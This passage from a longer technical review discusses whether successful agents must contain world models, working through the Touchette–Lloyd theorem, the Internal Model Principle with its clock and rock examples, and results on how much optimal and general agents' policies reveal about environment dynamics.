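| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column is lower than the first because the blind term in this game is one bit. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a player who always entered 11111 would turn both into 00000 and remove one bit of entropy without seeing anything. A player who sees three bits removes less than one bit, so the theorem doesn't imply that this player saw anything.

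Changing the starting distribution can give a stronger result. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four bits always guesses correctly and removes four bits of entropy, which shows that they used at least three bits of information. The result is stronger still if a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. No blind player can then reduce the entropy from any starting distribution, so the blind term is zero. The same player, tested on the same strings, must therefore have at least four bits of information, which is the amount they do have.

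The harsher game also shows why the blind term has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability, neither of them 00000. A player who sees which one it picked uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. A blind player can do no better than guess one of the two, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.5. So from the same start, one bit of information makes a difference of about 3.5 bits. The rule that a bit of information adds at most one bit of entropy reduction holds only when the comparison is with the best a blind player could achieve across all starting distributions. Harwood and Altair write that they took a long time to appreciate this.

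The theorem sets an upper limit on how much a regulator can reduce entropy, and a regulator with plenty of information may fall far short of it. A player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each never matches the computer, so the entropy stays at five bits, even though anyone watching could work out the whole string from the entries. A regulator can also reduce entropy without any information. Harwood and Altair compare ear plugs, which block noise without detecting it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which have to detect a sound to cancel it.

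They think that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. The game supports the claim that it isn't sufficient, since the perfect strategy is to copy the computer's string, which a wire could do. The mutual information here is also only about the system's current state, whereas Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measured what a policy reveals about how its environment works.

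### From less entropy to a particular goal

Low entropy can mean that a regulator reliably fails, so a version of the theorem for agents that pursue a goal would be useful. Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't work, because a blind policy that can start from any distribution can start from the state where its action does the most good. No regulator can improve on that, however much it knows. The inequality would be true, but we couldn't use it to learn anything about the regulator's information.

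In 2026 a Dovetail research fellow proved a version that avoids this problem. The agent's goal is a distribution G, which gives the probability that each outcome should have in each state. The agent's loss measures how far the actual distribution P is from the goal, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(G‖P) = G(z₁) log₂(G(z₁)/P(z₁)) + G(z₂) log₂(G(z₂)/P(z₂)) + …

This is zero when the two distributions match. The loss is its average over the states.

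The fellow compared the agent with a "blurred" copy of itself, which takes each action just as often overall but ignores the state. Both face the same starting distribution. The agent's advantage over its copy can't exceed the mutual information between state and action, apart from a correction that disappears if the agent meets its goal exactly. In that case, the bound holds because the outcomes of the agent and the copy can't differ by more than their actions do, and the average divergence between their actions is the mutual information.

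Suppose, for example, that it rains half the time and an agent has to go out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. It can take the umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home. An agent that always gets this right has zero loss. Its blurred copy takes an umbrella half the time whatever the weather, so it is right half the time and has a loss of one bit. The agent must therefore have at least one bit of information about the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem doesn't imply that the agent needs any information in this case, because a blind agent that always stays at home always fails, which also removes all uncertainty about the outcome.

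The goal can also be a distribution with high entropy. A good poker player has to mix raising, calling and folding, because opponents can exploit someone who always plays the same hand the same way. For most goals, the fellow gave a step-by-step method for calculating the lowest loss a blind agent could achieve. The blind term in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem is harder to calculate, because it involves every possible starting distribution.

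## Does success show that a system contains a model of its world?

The theorems above concern a regulator's response to the current state of a system, but a world model should also capture how the world changes over time. The Internal Model Principle, which the control theorist W. M. Wonham and others developed in the 1970s, seems to address this. People often take it to mean that a feedback controller must contain a working model of its environment. Harwood studied Wonham's abstract 1976 version to see whether it could serve as a selection theorem.

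### The Internal Model Principle

Let e be the state of the environment and c the state of the controller, so that the pair (e, c) describes the whole system. At each time step, a fixed, deterministic rule turns the current pair into the next. Some pairs are good, and the system succeeds only in the sense that it never leaves J, a set of good pairs.

One of the theorem's two main assumptions is that while the system is in J, the controller's next state depends only on its own current state. The reasoning is that a feedback controller responds to errors, and there are none while the system is in J.

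The other assumption is that two pairs in J count as different only if starting the system from one rather than the other would change the controller's state at some point. Otherwise, you merge them into one. Harwood treats this as a rule for describing the system, since it would be unreasonable to expect a controller to model a distinction that never affects it.

Suppose that two different pairs in J, (e₁, c) and (e₂, c), have the same controller state. Because the controller runs on its own, its next state is the same in both cases. The system is still in J, so the controller's states also match at every later step. The two pairs should then have counted as one, which is a contradiction, so each pair in J has its own controller state.

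Anyone who knows the rule and sees c can therefore work out e and everything that happens afterwards. In this sense the controller models the environment. Harwood prefers this to the Good Regulator Theorem's idea of a model, because it covers how the environment changes as well as what state it is in.

One reader asked whether the theorem just assumes its conclusion. Harwood said that sounded about right, and that the interesting claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions when they are doing their job.

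Harwood also claimed too much when he wrote that the controller and the environment are isomorphic, with each state of one matching exactly one state of the other. When a reader questioned the passage, he conceded that it was sloppy. The controller's state determines the environment's state, but not always the reverse. Suppose a light alternates between red and green while a controller repeatedly counts from 1 to 4. The pairs are (red, 1), (green, 2), (red, 3) and (green, 4). The count determines the colour, but each colour occurs with two different counts.

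### Two clocks, a rock and a spring

Harwood imagines two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. If you call the first the controller and the second the environment, they meet the theorem's conditions, because each runs on its own and you can read the state of one from the other. But if someone smashes the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock carries on as before, whereas Harwood expects an agent's world model to change when the world does.

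Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives a stranger example, in which the controller is a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave throws the rock up the beach if it is high, or drags it down to the seabed if it is low. Later waves don't affect the rock in either place, so its location records the height of the first wave. Its radiation follows a reliable pattern, so you can use it as a clock. From these two facts, you can work out the height of the current wave. The rock therefore satisfies the theorem, although it isn't modelling anything in the ordinary sense.

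Harwood's version simplifies the clock so that it shows only whether an even or odd number of hours has passed.

| Location of the rock | Wave at even hours | Wave at odd hours |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | High | Low |
| Seabed | Low | High |

He describes the match between rock and waves as one-to-one, but this is true only within a single run. Once the first wave has hit, the rock stays in one row of the table and alternates between two states, as the waves do. Across both possible runs the rock has four states and the waves have two, so a high wave could correspond to either of two rock states.

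Thobani makes the match one-to-one by grouping all the rock's states that go with the same wave height. But then you need a way to tell which group the rock is in without looking at the waves. Thobani's clock never repeats a state, so a list of the states in each group would be infinitely long. This seems a weak argument against the rock, because the waves are so regular that the small table above is enough to predict them. Thobani's other argument, that the rock itself doesn't use the match, is better.

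Harwood wants a model to respond to changes in the world, which rules out the clock and the rock but not the suspension spring of a bicycle, another of Thobani's examples. The height of the ground determines the length of the spring, so the spring mirrors every change in the ground. But you couldn't run the spring by itself to predict the ground ahead, because all its information comes from the ground beneath the wheel at that moment. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its actions. The spring example suggests that Harwood's causal link is not enough, though it may be necessary.

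### What Harwood would change

Harwood listed seven changes that would make the principle more useful for studying agents. Four of them concern causation and action:

- The world should affect the model, so that a change in one leads to a change in the other.
- The controller should not have to run on its own, because many real controllers keep correcting small errors without ever leaving the good states.
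- The theorem should represent the controller's actions, since neither the clock nor the rock does anything to its environment.
- The conditions should be harder to satisfy, so that things like the rock don't count as agents.

The principle assumes that the system is already in a good state, so it doesn't cover how the system got there or what the controller would do if something pushed the system out. An agent that optimises has to steer the world from bad states to good ones. Harwood points out that a detailed model of utopia wouldn't be enough to get you there, because you would also need a model of the world as it is now. He therefore wants a theorem that starts from bad states, allows for degrees of goodness, and shows that the controller models the bad states too.

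The remaining change is to allow randomness. If the waves came at random, the rock would soon stop matching them, and so would any other controller that ran on its own. Regulators in the Good Regulator and Touchette–Lloyd theorems respond to chance events but needn't track how the environment changes, whereas controllers in the Internal Model Principle track the changes without responding to them. Harwood would like to combine the two approaches.

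Harwood accepts that the theorem's proof is correct, and that an older version of the principle for linear systems describes useful controllers. But he concludes that the theorem isn't very helpful as a selection theorem for agent-like structure, because its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour and its conclusion leaves out the causal side of a world model. This seems right. The rock meets the conditions without being an agent, and an agent that keeps watching the world while things go well doesn't meet them.

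### A revision from 2026

In 2026 a Dovetail fellow proposed a revised principle. The fellow began by assuming that no two pairs in J share a controller state, instead of proving this from the two main assumptions. The theorem then shows only that the controller's states follow a rule that mirrors the system's, which is hardly surprising. The fellow suggested treating the principle as a definition of an internal model instead of a theorem.

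In the revised version, an observer can pick any pair (e, c), good or bad, and ask what state the controller would move to next. The controller's model is whatever the observer can deduce from the answers about how the whole system changes. In the two-clock example, the observer would learn that the Aberystwyth clock moves forward in the same way whatever the Brighton clock shows. The observer could deduce nothing from this about how the Brighton clock moves, unless also told that the two clocks always agree.

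The revision therefore covers bad states, and the controller no longer has to run on its own. A lucky match also no longer counts as a model. But the revision is still only a definition, not a theorem, and it doesn't allow for randomness. More importantly, it doesn't include the assumption that the controller achieves anything, so it can't show that success requires a model. The fellow called the work very preliminary and saw accounting for the controller's effectiveness as a crucial next step.

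### How much does the best policy reveal?

In their 2026 paper, Harwood and colleagues ask how much can be inferred from an agent's success. The environment has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, given the current state and action.

An observer who knows nothing about the dynamics treats all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely (a uniform prior). Harwood and colleagues prove that learning the best policy for a particular reward gives this observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the dynamics, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 10 × log₂ 4 = 20 bits.

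The agent sees the state, has no memory, and always takes the same action in a given state. The reward depends only on the state and can't be the same in every state, since every policy would then be equally good. The agent may be maximising its average reward over all time, its total over a fixed number of steps, or a total that gives less weight to later rewards. The number of bits is the same in each case, but for this to hold when there is only one step, the agent must have some chance of starting in every state.

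With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ possible policies, or about a million for 10 states and 4 actions. The proof shows that each policy is the only best one in an equal share of the possible environments.

Ties between policies are possible but almost never happen. The difference in value between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. Two different policies take different actions in at least one state. If the first policy's action there leads straight to the state with the highest reward, and every other action in every state leads to a random state, the first policy does better. The difference is therefore not zero everywhere, so the two policies tie only on a set with no volume.

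If one policy is best in some environment, swapping what certain actions do creates an environment where another policy is best and does just as well. These swaps don't change the volume of any set of environments, so each policy is best in an equal share of them, 1/mⁿ. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities to that fraction of their original volume, which provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

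Any prior that treats the actions alike gives the same answer as a uniform prior, and no prior gives a higher one. An observer who already knows something about what the actions do may learn less, and one who knows the dynamics exactly learns nothing.

### Why the bits don't locate a model

Suppose a mouse is either hungry or fed, gets a reward for being fed, and can open a yellow box or a blue one. Its best policy in each state is to open the box that is more likely to leave it fed. From this policy, you can learn which box is better in each state, which is two bits of information. But you can't tell whether the yellow box leaves the mouse fed 60% of the time and the blue one 40%, or 99% and 1%.

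The gap is much bigger with 10 states and 4 actions. There are 40 combinations of state and action, and each needs nine probabilities, since the ten must sum to one. A complete model would contain 360 numbers, but the policy provides 20 bits about them in total.

The theorem also doesn't specify what form the information takes inside the agent. A lookup table with ten rows, each naming one of four actions, takes 20 bits to write down. It carries all the information the theorem describes, but it can't predict anything.

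Harwood and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that an optimal agent needs. The agent must carry this much information internally, because its internal workings produce its policy. But the information could be just ten rows of a table, and "world model" seems too strong a term for that. They accept that they are a long way from showing that the information has the structure of a world model. They also suggest reading the result as an upper bound on how large a model an observer could infer from the agent's actions in this setting. It isn't yet clear how much a policy reveals if it is only nearly optimal, or if the agent has a memory or sees only part of the state.

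### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume that the agent sees the whole environment and can get from any state to any other. Someone gives it goals with up to d steps, and on each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that an observer can then estimate every transition probability p from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

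√(2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.7 and d = 101, an agent that is half as successful as possible still reveals the probability to within about 0.09.

The observer works out p by giving the agent a choice of two goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability p = 0.7. The agent has to press it 100 times, and can aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 69 or less, and "at most k" when k is 70 or more. The observer infers p from the value of k at which the agent switches.

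Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent that cares only about the next step puts no limits on any transition probability. This is consistent with the n log₂ m result, which covers such agents too, because you can learn from the mouse's policy which box is better but not how often either box works.

This is much stronger evidence of a model than a policy for a single reward, because the observer can recover the environment's actual dynamics. However, Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, a lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Cifuentes (2026), who is also at Dovetail, extended the result to agents that see only part of the environment and to settings with more randomness in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under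 Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests. The agent may act randomly and see only part of its environment. In each test it bets on what it would observe after a given series of actions. To score close to the best possible average, it must usually bet the right way when the odds are far from even. Its memory must also distinguish between most of the histories that call for opposite bets, even if those histories end with the same observation.

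A driver reaches a crossroads that looks the same from every direction and bets on whether the left turn leads home. It does with probability 0.9 if the driver came from the north, and 0.1 if they came from the south. A driver who remembers which way they came can bet correctly 90% of the time. If both directions are equally common, a driver who doesn't remember will be right half the time, however they bet. So doing well requires one bit of memory, but not a map.

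These bets show only whether the agent treats an outcome as more or less likely than not. Nayebi proves that environments with different probabilities can lead to the same best bets. To recover the probabilities, the observer must offer the agent a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. Even then, the agent need not keep track of anything the tests don't cover.
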